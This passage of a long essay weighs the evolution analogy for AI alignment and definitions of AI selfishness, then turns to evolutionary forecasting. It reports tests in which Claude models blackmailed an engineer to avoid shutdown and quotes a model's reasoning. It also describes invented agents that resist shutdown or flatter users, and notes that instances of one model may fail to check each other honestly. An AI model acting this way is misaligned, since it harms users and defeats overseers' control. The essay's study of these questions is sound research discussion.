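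Soares likens training to evolution. The two are similar in that natural selection changes genomes, and training changes weights, in small steps that tend to improve results. But the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes and the AI writer Jacob Cannell think a genome is more like training code. In the 2023 dialogue, Cannell describes the genome as a compact program that sets up the brain's initial structure and its method of learning. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, far too few to specify the strengths of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections, so experience has to set most of them, just as training sets a model's weights.

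The contraception example supports a different conclusion if training an AI corresponds to a person's lifetime of learning rather than to evolution. A child's brain learns from pleasure, pain and other people's approval, and it receives no signal when a gene is copied. An adult who uses contraception still gets much of what that learning rewarded. The fault would then lie mainly in the reward, a failure of outer alignment, and the example would be little evidence about whether a learner adopts the goal its training rewards.

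People don't simply want whatever triggers their brain's reward system. Most would refuse a drug that gave them constant pleasure if taking it meant losing their families. So even if we compare an AI's training reward to the brain's reward system, a learner's goals can differ from its reward, though we can't infer from humans how large the difference would be in an AI.

### Whether culture explains the human case

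The AI researcher Quintin Pope goes further in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), arguing that the sudden rise of human abilities had a cause that AI training lacks. In most species, Pope says, what an animal learns is lost when it dies, but human culture preserved some of what people learned. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while natural selection updates the genome once. Even if culture kept only a ten-thousandth of what people learned, it would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution.

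These figures are only illustrative, because they count a change in one brain and a change in a species' genome as equal steps. Culture also developed more gradually than they suggest, since young songbirds and chimpanzees learn from their elders too. But the figures show how much learning was lost before people could pass it on.

Pope sees no comparable waste in AI, because developers use most of their computing power on one large training run and keep the result. To repeat the human case, they would have to build a learner whose own objective left out human values, give it about a billion times more optimising power than the process that built it, and then let it run unsupervised. Pope thinks no sensible developer would do this, even one who cared only about performance.

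Pope also rejects the idea that evolution "trained" people in the ancestral environment and then released them into the modern one. People born today learn from infancy in a world with contraceptives and sweeteners. Ancient and modern people are therefore products of separate training runs, and comparing them doesn't show what happens when one trained system moves to a new setting. This is a good objection to the analogy as Soares states it. But a related worry remains, because developers also reuse old training methods in new runs, and a score that worked well for training a weak model may work badly for a strong one.

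Byrnes agrees that the genome resembles training code but draws a more worrying conclusion. Human brains have changed little in 100,000 years, yet people went from stone tools to nuclear weapons without an outside teacher, by producing new ideas, discarding the bad ones and building on the rest. In early 2025 Byrnes argued that language models had improved because people supplied more data and better training, and that no public model could yet do this kind of open-ended learning to any significant degree. If so, the sharp left turn still lay ahead, and the good behaviour of existing models couldn't show how an AI would behave after it.

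Pope accepts that AI could improve very quickly, either by doing AI research or by seeking out its own training data. Pope considers the second riskier, because a model's values depend much more on its data than on the design of its network, but expects alignment methods to keep working in both cases with ordinary engineering. The two writers therefore disagree more about whether an AI would keep behaving well over a long period of teaching itself than about human history.

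Pope goes too far in concluding that forecasters should never cite evolution, even as an illustration. If humans' sudden improvement had a special cause, it is little evidence of how suddenly AI will improve. But human evolution can still illustrate that a process may select for one thing and produce agents that pursue another.

### Whether evolution succeeded

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Cannell argues that human evolution is a case of successful alignment, because what matters is the final outcome and humans are more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical species of great ape. There are about 8 billion people and perhaps 300,000 chimpanzees. The human population grew even though forms of the condom have existed for at least 5,000 years. Cannell adds that if intelligence usually stopped a species from reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of other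 intelligent species that died out. Nobody has found any, but this is weak evidence, because we know of only one species that became intelligent enough to leave ruins.

A pseudonymous critic, TekhneMakre, replied that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, even if total numbers fall. Suppose each of 1,000 animals would normally leave one offspring. Half carry a gene that harms the whole group but harms its carriers less, so carriers leave 0.95 offspring each and the others leave 0.85. The population falls to 900, while the gene's share rises from 50 to 53 per cent. People do poorly by this standard. A man who wanted above all to spread his genes would donate as much sperm as he could, but few men do.

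Cannell answered that selection also acts on groups and species, so a gene that ruins its carriers' species will eventually disappear with it. In the later dialogue, TekhneMakre stopped claiming that humans are misaligned with evolution, reasoning that evolution doesn't plan and so has no goal to be misaligned with. TekhneMakre kept the simpler claim that a process selected very strongly for one thing and produced an optimiser that tried to do another, which is enough for the analogy.

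Population size is also a doubtful measure of what people want. Technology made people powerful, and for a time that power increased the population. TekhneMakre would rather look at what people do when they have a free choice. Birth rates have fallen below replacement level in many rich countries, where people have the most control over how many children they have. Cannell calls forecasts of failure circular because the failure hasn't happened yet, but the decline in birth rates is already visible and is reasonable evidence.

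Cannell's optimism also depends on there being many AIs. A population can serve a goal well even if most of its members don't, because their differences average out. Cannell concedes that this protection would disappear if the first very capable AI took over the world. As a comparison, he imagines one medieval person taking over the world by magic, and gives a 50 to 90 per cent chance that the resulting world would still score reasonably well on genetic fitness.

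### Experiments on how trained values carry over

Researchers no longer have to rely on human history to study how trained values carry over to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated a fault in Anthropic's Claude 4 models, which, in fictional test scenarios, sometimes blackmailed an engineer who was about to shut them down. They measured how often a model gave in to the temptation to blackmail someone, sabotage research, or frame someone for a crime.

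The team thinks Claude behaved this way because it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict a vast amount of text. Claude's later safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations and hardly covered agents that act through tools. On this view, Claude treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. It misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. The team also considered whether training had rewarded the misbehaviour by accident, but decided that this was not the main cause.

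*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that language models absorb human values from human writing. They probably do, and no genome had such a source of values, but human writing also includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous machines, which complicates the argument.

The team then gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over the three temptations.

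| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

The result in the second row is the best experimental support for the worry about inner goals. The model was trained on about 10,000 examples of an AI doing the right thing in situations much like the test, yet it still failed more than two-thirds as often as before. Copying good behaviour evidently did not give it the reasons behind that behaviour, and adding the reasons worked far better.

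The last row supports the critics. In those examples, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and asked Claude for advice. Claude faced no temptation and used no tools, so the examples were very unlike the test. Yet training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about temptations like those in the test. It also gave the best overall result for misaligned behaviour in a separate automated audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this revision, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent.

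In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave well. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. In further tests, the benefits of such training lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results.

All this evidence comes from fairly small models in a limited set of invented situations. The team doesn't claim that its methods would stop a model from cheating if later training rewarded cheating. It also warns that training directly on a test can be risky, because a model may learn to pass the test but still misbehave elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on artificial temptations, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus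 4.5.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, found that fixes devised by an AI similarly carried over. Their system, built on Claude Opus 4.8, searched the research literature, then proposed, tested and refined ways to train models out of ten faults, including deception and flattery. Its best methods also helped on a test it had not used for development and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours.

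The result fits Pope's expectation that alignment methods would carry over. The system also produced ideas, tested them and built on the better ones, which is a limited version of the process Byrnes said was missing in early 2025. But people chose the faults and the tests, so the experiment doesn't show what an AI would come to value if it set its own direction.

A more recent assessment from inside Anthropic is less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team, which studies the internal workings of models, has moved towards immediate safety problems, partly because Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Newer models can also solve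 more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes their behaviour harder to explain.

Lindsey's assessment is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that the most obvious kind of training had narrow effects. Together, they suggest that how well values carry over depends heavily on the training method. Neither source supports the view that training always gives a model the intended values, or that it almost never does.

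### What the analogy still adds

The contraception example was most useful before anyone could run such experiments. It showed that strong selection for a result need not create a desire for that result, and it gave researchers a reason to test models in unfamiliar situations. It can't show that training with reasons works better than training with examples alone, or that training on advice to users can reduce blackmail. Natural selection doesn't involve explanations, so human history contains no comparable trial.

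Nobody has tested an AI that could escape all human control, because a failure in such a test might be irreversible. The analogy with evolution is meant to fill this gap in the experimental evidence. Soares and Byrnes worry about an AI gaining this ability to escape, but one disputed case from human history is a poor basis for estimating the probability of what would follow. Tests on successively more capable models would be a better guide, because they could show whether values carry over less well as abilities grow.

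Hubinger, whose paper made the argument prominent, doesn't think that training usually produces alien goals in current models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Hubinger judged most current language models to be "pretty well aligned" and said it would be a close call between the considered values of Claude 3 Opus and those of an average person. Hubinger remained very worried about later systems.

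### Misaligned without being selfish

If this kind of misalignment occurs, the AI need not be selfish. People who depart from what natural selection favours often become less selfish in the evolutionary sense. A woman who has no children and spends her life caring for other people's has given up fitness to help them. By contrast, Cline, a fertility doctor who secretly used his own sperm to father his patients' children, is one of the few people TekhneMakre counts as probably pursuing genetic fitness.

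An AI might similarly acquire a misguided concern for others. For example, it might want to keep every user happy, and so lie to them. It might also care about something that benefits nobody, such as green signs. Either AI would be misaligned, even if it valued its own survival only as a means to its goals.

Kutasov and colleagues print a transcript from the blackmail tests in which a model assigned to serve American interests learns that an employee named Kyle is going to wipe it. The model decides to blackmail Kyle by threatening to expose an affair. Its written reasoning is that "my primary directive is to serve American interests" and that being wiped would end its ability to do so. If that reasoning is accurate, survival was a means to the model's assigned goal and not an unconditional goal, so the model was not selfish in Boudry and Friederich's sense, even though it chose blackmail.

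## What "selfish" and "altruistic" could mean for an AI

The model that chose to blackmail Kyle was not selfish in Boudry and Friederich's sense, but Hendrycks would call it selfish if blackmail helped models like it spread. So whether a forecast that AI will be selfish comes true can depend on which definition is used.

Evolutionary selfishness and altruism depend on effects on fitness, while the psychological kinds depend on whether an agent's ultimate aim is its own good or someone else's. In *What Is Evolutionary Altruism?*, the philosopher Elliott Sober (2020) stresses how much the everyday idea of altruism differs from the biological one.

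### Effects on fitness

Hamilton sorted social behaviour by what it does to the actor's number of offspring and to the recipient's. West, Griffin and Gardner (2007), in *Social semantics*, set out his scheme as a table:

| | Recipient gains | Recipient loses |
|---|---|---|
| **Actor gains** | Mutual benefit | Selfishness |
| **Actor loses** | Altruism | Spite |

Hamilton supplied three of the names. West and colleagues proposed "mutual benefit" for the remaining case, because biologists were using several words for it.

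This scheme doesn't depend on motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* points out that some of the most interesting altruists are insects, which presumably have no conscious thoughts. So we can apply the scheme to an AI without first deciding whether it has a mind.

We need to choose a time span over which to count an action's effects. West and colleagues count them over the actor's whole life, so an animal that helps a partner today and gets more help back later has not been altruistic. On this view, Trivers's "reciprocal altruism" is mutual benefit. An assistant that refuses to flatter people might lose users this month but gain back more than it lost over the year as people come to trust it. Its honesty would look like altruism if we counted only the first month, but like mutual benefit if we counted the whole year.

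Whether behaviour counts as altruistic also depends on the baseline it is compared with. Suppose two animals would each have ten offspring. One gives up two of them to do something that produces six extra, which the pair share equally. It ends up with 11 and its idle partner with 13. Some theorists of group selection call such behaviour "weakly altruistic" because the helper does worse than its partner. But the helper still has one more offspring than if it had done nothing, so West and colleagues class its behaviour as mutual benefit.

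The scheme fits AI less well when the recipient is a person. An AI's fitness depends on copying and imitation, while a person's is their number of children. A chatbot that talks someone into a ruinous investment may not change how many children that person has. To describe the harm, we have to replace human fitness with something like well-being. Results such as Hamilton's rule then don't carry over, because they require the effects on both parties to be measured in the same unit.

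### The gene's point of view

Dawkins called genes selfish as a metaphor. A gene behaves as if it were selfish when its effects lead to more copies of it. Boudry and Friederich explain that the metaphor suits genes better than animals because an animal's body lasts for one generation, while a gene can persist through its copies for millions of years.

Selfish genes can produce altruistic animals. A worker bee that stings an intruder dies, which makes it an altruist in Hamilton's scheme. Its genes still spread, because the relatives it saves carry many of the same ones. Biologists can also explain this in terms of the bee's inclusive fitness, which is its own reproduction plus its effects on its relatives' reproduction, weighted by relatedness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the two accounts are mathematically equivalent, though most people find the gene's point of view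 easier to follow.

For an AI, the thing copied could be a file of weights, a written instruction, or a habit that developers train into one model after another. But almost anything that spreads is selfish in this sense, including a good recipe. Boudry and Friederich think the metaphor is most useful for things that spread without anyone deliberately choosing them, such as superstitions, addictions and tunes that get stuck in people's heads, and much less useful for things people copy after careful thought.

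### Spreading one's own information

Hendrycks applies the gene's point of view to AI agents. He calls behaviour selfish when it spreads the agent's own information, often at others' expense. By this definition, a chatbot that begs people not to turn it off is selfish, because some of them will protect it. So is one that imitates a dead relative, and one that helps engineers build AIs that perform better but are harder to understand. An AI manager that lays off thousands of workers is selfish even if it is only being efficient. An AI that made sacrifices for other AIs but not for people would also be selfish, because similar AIs carry similar information.

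The word "often" leaves it unclear whether selfish behaviour must harm someone. If it need not, then a translation program that spreads because it translates well is selfish, and the forecast that successful AIs will be selfish is true almost by definition. If it must, the forecast is important but needs evidence that the AIs that spread will do harm.

Hendrycks also moves from behaviour to motives when he infers in his introduction that selfish AIs "will have no motivation to cooperate with humans". That doesn't follow from his definition, because a program with no motives can be selfish in his sense, and an AI might spread its information best by cooperating. He says in his appendix that selfishness can work through cooperation as well as competition, though he expects AIs to compete with people by default.

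### What an agent ultimately wants

Philosophers who argue about altruism usually mean something psychological. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* separates ultimate desires, which are for things a person wants for their own sake, from instrumental desires, which are for things wanted as a means to something else. If someone wants to walk to Main Street only to get an espresso at the café there, the desire to walk is instrumental. People are altruists in this sense if they sometimes have an ultimate desire for someone else's well-being. Egoists such as Thomas Hobbes held that every ultimate desire is self-interested.

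Many desires are neither egoistic nor altruistic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* gives the example of wanting to destroy an enemy for its own sake, which benefits neither party. People may also want to do their duty or preserve great works of art. An AI that ultimately wanted to finish its task, or reach green signs, would also be neither selfish nor altruistic.

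Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson showed in 1998 that an organism can be altruistic in either the psychological or the evolutionary sense without being altruistic in the other. Parents who love their children for the children's sake are psychological altruists, yet caring for children usually raises the parents' fitness. The worker bee lowers its own fitness but may have no desires.

It is hard to tell an ultimate desire from an instrumental one, because both can lead to the same act. From the early 1980s, the psychologist Daniel Batson ran experiments to separate them. In the best known, volunteers watched a woman called Elaine apparently receiving electric shocks, and they could offer to take her place. If they refused, some had to keep watching, while others could leave. People who help only to relieve their own distress should leave when they can. When leaving was easy, most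 volunteers who felt little empathy for Elaine left, but most of those who felt a lot still offered to take the shocks. This counts against the idea that they helped only to relieve their own distress. It doesn't rule out other selfish explanations, such as helping to avoid guilt, and Batson tested several of those later.

The same method could work on an AI. If an agent resists shutdown, researchers can promise it that another agent will finish its work. An agent that cared only about the work should then stop resisting. The test works only if the agent believes the promise, just as Batson's worked only if volunteers believed the shocks were real.

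The philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz count a person's desire for another's good as a form of altruism even if it was learned through reward. They accept that such a desire has an egoistic source, because learning from reward evolved to benefit the learner. Someone could similarly object that a model is selfish if it learned to care about people for their own sake only because developers rewarded it for caring. This objection is weaker for AI than for humans, because developers designed the reward to serve their own purposes and not the model's.

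Boudry and Friederich use a narrower, psychological definition, in which a selfish AI has survival as an unconditional goal. This applies only to an AI with "situational awareness", meaning some understanding of what it is, how people trained it and how it affects the world. It is often useful to describe a chess program as trying to win, but the program has no conception of itself and its goal ends with the game.

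Boudry and Friederich's definition of selfishness captures the fear that an AI would resist being switched off, but it leaves out other kinds of selfishness. Most philosophers would call an AI an egoist if it wanted as much pleasure as possible and didn't mind being switched off afterwards, but it would not be selfish on this definition. Boudry and Friederich also don't say what would make an AI altruistic.

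### Four cases

We can compare the definitions using four invented cases. In each case, the actor is a model, including all copies of its weights, and people gain or lose well-being.

- **The flattering assistant** agrees with its users' mistakes because it ultimately wants them to feel happy. They make worse decisions, but they keep choosing it over more honest rivals, and its developer builds the next version from it.
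- **The tax agent** blocks an attempt to shut it down, finishes its user's tax return, and then allows the shutdown. It cares only about completing the return. The company that runs it finds out, withdraws the model and trains the habit out of its other models.
- **The building controller** runs on a server in a basement, and no other copy exists. During a fire it uses the last battery power to open a door for a stranger, because it wants the stranger to live, and its weights burn. Landlords who had never used such a system hear of the rescue and install the developer's other models, which have the same disposition to protect people.
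- **The scheduling program** has no aims. It does the work of a firm's clerks more cheaply, the clerks lose their jobs, and other firms buy copies.

| | Effects on fitness | Ultimate motive | Gene's point of view | Hendrycks | Boudry and Friederich |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering assistant | Selfish | Altruistic | Selfish | Selfish | Not selfish |
| Tax agent | Altruistic | Neither | Not selfish | Not selfish | Not selfish |
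| Building controller | Altruistic | Altruistic | Selfish | Unclear | Not selfish |
| Scheduling program | Selfish | Neither | Selfish | Selfish | Not selfish |

The flattering assistant has good motives but harms people. Retraining it to care more about its users' happiness might make the problem worse.

A safety engineer would probably worry most about the tax agent, because it defeated an attempt to switch it off. Yet it is not selfish under any of the five definitions. Judged by its effects on fitness, it was even altruistic towards the user, because the model lost its chance to spread and the user gained a finished tax return. The same act was spiteful towards the company, which lost control of its own system. Whether the agent counts as selfish also depends on what happened afterwards. If the company had not noticed, and customers had come to prefer agents that always finish the job,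 the model would have spread. It would then have been selfish in Hendrycks's sense, even with the same act and the same aim.

Like the worker bee, the building controller destroyed itself, but its disposition spread through other models that had the same disposition. The rescue harmed nobody, so Hendrycks's verdict depends on whether selfish behaviour has to be at someone's expense.

Nothing in the table is selfish by Boudry and Friederich's definition. The tax agent would have been selfish if it had understood its own situation and had kept resisting shutdown after finishing the return, when it had no task left.

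### Which thing is the self

All these verdicts assume that the self is a model. In *The Pando Problem*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit argues that AIs have no single obvious self. Pando is a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspen trunks in Utah, all growing from one root system. Each trunk is an individual in the sense that cutting it down leaves the others standing, but the whole grove is also a single organism. A person's body and mind go together, so we don't ask which of them reached the top of Everest, but the equivalent parts of an AI can separate.

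An AI's "self" could be the instance that answers in a single conversation, the weights that many instances share, or the lineage, since people often treat a model as the same individual after several updates if it keeps its name and manner. Kulveit adds the persona, or character. The same weights can produce a polite assistant or a sneaky one, depending on their instructions and fine-tuning, and a developer could probably recreate one model's character in another by training it on enough of the first model's conversations. He compares this to recognising a child as the reincarnation of a Tibetan lama and raising the child accordingly.

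Suppose 1,000 instances of a model share a data centre, and computing power runs short. One instance deletes itself so that the others can finish their work. Customers are pleased with the results and order more copies. The deletion is altruistic if the self is the instance, because the instance lost everything and others gained, but it is mutually beneficial if the self is the weights, because the weights survive and are copied more, and the customers gain too.

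Now suppose the instance had spent a year as one user's companion, and its character existed only in notes that were deleted with it. If the self is the persona, the same deletion is altruism again, because the persona is gone for good. If the self is the lineage, whether the deletion is altruistic depends on what the developer builds next. The lineage ends if the developer dislikes instances that delete themselves and bases its next model on a different one.

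A game described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy helps show the difference between an instance and its weights. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to help the other. If both help, each has 11 offspring. If neither helps, each has 5. If only one helps, the helper has none and the other has 20. A player that counts only its own offspring always does better by not helping, because it has 20 instead of 11 if the other player helps, and 5 instead of none if the other doesn't.

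Suppose instead that the players are two instances of one model, and that their offspring are further copies of it. Every copy has the same weights, so only the total matters for how widely the weights spread. Mutual help produces 22 copies, one-sided help 20, and no help 10. An instance that helps gives something up, but its help increases the total whether or not the other instance helps. An observer watching two instances help each other could not tell from their behaviour whether they were generous individuals or parts of one self-serving whole.

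This matters for safety because some plans rely on AIs to act as rivals, for example by having one check another's work. Kulveit suggests trying to make your two hands fence each other with toothpicks. Staging a fight is easy, but having a real one is hard because each hand's controller knows too much about the other. Two instances of one model may have a similar problem. Kulveit also warns of the opposite mistake of assuming that an AI has a person's stable identity and lasting motives when its behaviour depends heavily on context.

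The persona is the strangest candidate, because it could spread without the weights being moved. Kulveit asked ChatGPT 4.5 to write some stories from an AI's perspective. In one, a chatbot that is about to be replaced urges its user to save their conversations and train a freely available model on them, so that its persona can survive. If the user agreed, a security team guarding the company's weights would not see them being taken. The story is fiction written on request, so it isn't evidence that chatbots want this. But it shows how someone who looks for selfish behaviour only in the weights could miss it.

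### Selves made of people and AI

A person and an AI might also form a single self. In Rainey's imagined society, where children inherit copies of their parents' AI systems, selection would act on each pair as a unit. Rainey (2026) explains in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* that a pair would qualify only if it left descendant pairs that resemble it. A central AI that everyone consults but that never reproduces could change which people do well without creating any such pairs. A new unit could arise if AIs that copied themselves became lasting partners of particular people, or if parents passed AI on to their children.

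An experiment in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* shows that a strategy's success can depend on which units are under selection. Rainey's colleagues filled 60 small wells with equal numbers of red and green bacteria, which together glowed yellow. The green ones grew faster. Every 48 hours the researchers chose 30 wells and moved two samples from each into fresh wells. When they chose at random, the green bacteria had taken over after 35 rounds. When they chose the yellowest wells, the mixtures survived. Outgrowing the red bacteria helped a green cell when only cells were under selection, but when whole communities were too, it could leave the community, including its green cells, without descendants.

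An AI that gave up chances to spread in order to help its owner's family would be altruistic if the self were the AI alone. If the self were the pair of AI and owner, the same help might be how the pair reproduced. Pairing would not necessarily be safe for people, because a pair could succeed even if the person in it did badly. Rainey points out that selection on the pair would not depend on which partner came first or which one was in charge.

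Rainey's example is a business. Companies compete but don't normally have offspring. If a company stored its routines and knowledge in an AI, it could copy that AI into a new office, which would hire new people and run in much the same way. Competition would then favour the combinations of AI and staff that produced the most successful copies, and Rainey expects those combinations to select people who comply with the AI's decisions. If the self is the whole business, a definition of selfishness based on the business's fitness would not count the staff's loss of independence as harm to others.

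Part of a larger self can also become a separate self. Rainey describes a tumour that began as cells in one dog's body and became its own lineage, spreading between dogs and living at their expense. Growth that was a malfunction of the first dog is successful reproduction for the tumour.

For now, the human-AI pair is a poor choice of self for most purposes, because people change their AI systems often and seldom inherit them, though Rainey notes that parents already hand down phones with their apps and data.

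### Whether an AI has interests at all

Boudry doubts that current AI has a self that could be selfish. In *What Does AI Want?* he argues that selfishness requires a "locus of interest", something that stands to gain or lose. Genes have interests in this thin sense because their effects determine how common they become, but he sees no such feedback for a language model in use.

The argument is right about a single instance. An instance that lies to a user in a ten-minute conversation will leave no more copies than one that tells the truth. The argument is less convincing for the weights, or for a habit such as flattery, which becomes more common if customers like it and developers build later models from the ones customers prefer. Boudry and Friederich recommend the gene's point of view for things that people copy without much thought, such as addictions and earworms. An AI habit that spread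 because customers enjoyed it, without anyone having chosen it, would be similar. Some AI habits therefore have interests under Boudry's test, in the same thin sense that genes do.

Something can also act in its own favour without replicating. Engineers could build a single robot that guarded its battery and fled from anyone who tried to switch it off. It would have no ancestors, rivals or descendants, and so no interests by Boudry's test. He could fairly reply that the robot had only a narrow programmed target, whereas an evolved animal has a coherent sense of self and drives that hold in every context. But anyone trying to switch the robot off would still need to know what it would probably do.

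Séb Krier of Google criticised Plan A, one of the AI Futures Project's published scenarios of AI's future, for assuming that capable AI must come as a "unitary entity" with drives of its own. The group replied that researchers inside AI companies talk about models' motivations because doing so is "useful and predictive". Boudry objects that the group takes for granted that drives are the only way to make sense of AI behaviour. He also thinks it misread Krier as predicting many AIs instead of one, when Krier was doubting that any single system has goals coherent enough to make it one agent.

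The reply sets a reasonable standard, but each claim about an AI's motives has to meet it separately. We can predict a chess program's moves very well by assuming that it wants to win. Assuming that it also wants to survive doesn't improve those predictions, so there is no reason to do so. For the tax agent, "it wants to finish the tax return" and "it wants to survive" both predict that it will resist being shut down halfway through. The predictions differ only once the return is complete, so researchers should look at what the agent does then.

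The same method can test Krier's doubt. A coherent agent should pursue the same goal under different names, instructions and circumstances. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude misbehaved more often when a test scenario gave it another name, which suggests that its motives in those tests depended partly on the role it was playing. That supports Boudry's caution about treating a model as one agent with one set of drives. But a drive that appears only in some roles can still help predict what a model will do in those roles.

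### What a usable definition must specify

A definition of "selfish" or "altruistic" can settle real cases only if it specifies the self, the beneficiary, the currency (what is gained or lost), the time span and the baseline. For example, a forecaster might predict that, over the next two years, versions of an assistant that flatter people will gain more users than otherwise identical versions that don't, and that the flattering versions' users will lose more money through bad decisions. Here the flattering version is both the self and the beneficiary, and it gains at its users' expense. The currencies are users for the assistant and money for the people who use it. The time span is two years, and the baseline is the same assistant without the flattery.

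Changing the time period, the baseline or the measure of benefit can change the result. Over ten years, users might learn to avoid flatterers. Even the flatterer's users might be better off than they would be with no assistant. If the forecaster counted satisfaction instead of money, flattery might count as mutual benefit.

A psychological forecast needs the same details in a different form. The measure is what the agent will give up, and the baseline is a situation in which survival no longer serves any other goal. A forecaster might predict that an agent will sabotage its own finished work to avoid being switched off, in most trials and under several personas. The self would then be whatever the agent sacrificed the work to preserve. If the agent let its instance end once it had copied its weights elsewhere, it was not protecting the instance.

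## What evolutionary theory can forecast, in biology and beyond it

A forecaster who has defined "selfish" precisely still needs a reason to expect one outcome over another. Hendrycks, like Müller and his co-authors, takes that reason from evolutionary theory. How strong a reason it is depends partly on how well the theory has predicted outcomes in biology, where researchers can count offspring and sometimes rerun evolution from the same starting point.

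*Towards evolutionary predictions* (Wortel, Agashe and colleagues, 2022) describes predictions by their scope (which feature of the population they concern), their horizon (how far ahead they reach), their precision, and their risk (how unlikely the outcome seemed beforehand). Predicting that bacteria will become resistant to an antibiotic is low-risk if some already carry resistance, while predicting which mutation will spread and by when is riskier and more useful.

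### A mammal described in advance

Ants, termites and honeybees are eusocial, meaning that a queen breeds while sterile workers help to raise her young. In the early 1970s biologists knew of no vertebrate that lived this way. The entomologist Richard Alexander had argued that parental care was central to the evolution of eusociality in insects. Critics replied that birds and mammals also care for their young, so some of them should have become eusocial too. Alexander responded by working out what a eusocial vertebrate would be like.

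Braude (1997) recounts in *The Predictive Power of Evolutionary Biology and the Discovery of Eusociality* that Alexander started from termites that nest in logs. A colony needs a safe nest that workers can enlarge, with plenty of food close by. Few logs could hold a colony of vertebrates, so the nest would be underground, and this suggested a burrowing rodent. It would eat large roots and tubers, because small, scattered food suits animals that forage alone. Plants grow such tubers to survive a dry season, and only hard clay would keep out digging predators, so he placed the animal in the open woodland or scrub of Africa. Its main enemy would be something like a snake, which could enter the burrow but which a few self-sacrificing defenders could stop.

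Alexander gave this description in lectures in 1975 and 1976. After one of them, the mammalogist Terry Vaughan told him it was a "perfect description" of the naked mole-rat, an East African rodent. Jennifer Jarvis had studied the animal's ecology and physiology, but nobody yet knew about its social life. Later observations showed the species was eusocial.

Alexander made his detailed prediction before he knew the answer. But the naked mole-rat had already evolved, so he didn't have to say when eusociality would appear, or how many rodents in similar conditions would develop it. Not all his conditions were essential either, since the Damaraland mole-rat, which many biologists also class as eusocial, digs in sand rather than hard clay. His reasoning identified conditions that favour eusociality, but it didn't show that eusociality will evolve wherever they hold.

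### Influenza a year ahead

Influenza forecasters have to predict timing as well. The World Health Organization chooses the strains for each vaccine about 12 months before the peak of the season, because the usual vaccine is grown in chicken eggs and takes six to eight months to develop. Forecasters estimate each strain's current share of infections and its fitness, then project its growth. They judge fitness partly from the virus's family tree, since a strain with many recent branches is probably spreading fast.

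Small errors in measured fitness lead to forecast errors that grow quickly. Suppose a strain causes 10 per cent of infections, and forecasters think it is growing 5 per cent a week faster than the rest, when the true figure is 3 per cent. After 12 weeks, they will expect it to cause 17 per cent of infections, when it actually causes 14 per cent. Their forecast for a year ahead will be 58 per cent, compared with an actual share of 34 per cent.

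Huddleston and Bedford (2025), in *Timely vaccine strain selection and genomic surveillance improve evolutionary forecast accuracy*, measured forecast errors by making forecasts from past data on H3N2, the fastest-evolving type of seasonal influenza. The results below are for groups of related strains that started with at least 10 per cent of the virus population, given the usual three-month delay in sharing genetic sequences.

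| Months ahead | Average error (percentage points) | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 50 |
| 6 | 15 | 75 |
| 9 | 19 | 79 |
| 12 | 20 | 78 |

A forecast that is wrong by 20 points on average is rough, but vaccine makers still have to choose strains. *Predictive evolutionary modelling for influenza virus by site-based dynamics of mutations* describes a forecasting method, beth-1, that was also tested on seasons that had not yet happened. It reports that the strains beth-1 chose matched the viruses that later circulated at least as well as the current vaccine did. Wortel and colleagues estimate that influenza forecasts are useful up to about one year ahead.

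### Twelve flasks of bacteria

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* in identical flasks. Every day his laboratory moved 1 per cent of each population into fresh glucose solution, which allowed six to seven generations a day. The team froze samples every 500 generations, so researchers can revive old bacteria and make them compete with their descendants. Michigan State University's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025) reports that the populations had passed 82,000 generations.

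Their average fitness, measured as growth rate in competition, has been quite predictable. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 generations predicted a further gain of 1.7 per cent over the next 10,000, while a rival curve, in which fitness approached a ceiling, predicted only 0.5 per cent. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, ran more than 1,100 competitions and found a gain of 2.7 per cent in the nine populations they could test. The difference between this and the first curve's prediction is small enough to be chance.

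After about 31,500 generations, bacteria in one population began to eat citrate, which no curve had predicted, and their descendants took over. The flasks contained a large amount of citrate, but *E. coli* normally can't eat it when oxygen is present. *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (Minnich and Hovde, 2025) reports that none of the other populations had done the same after another 20 years.

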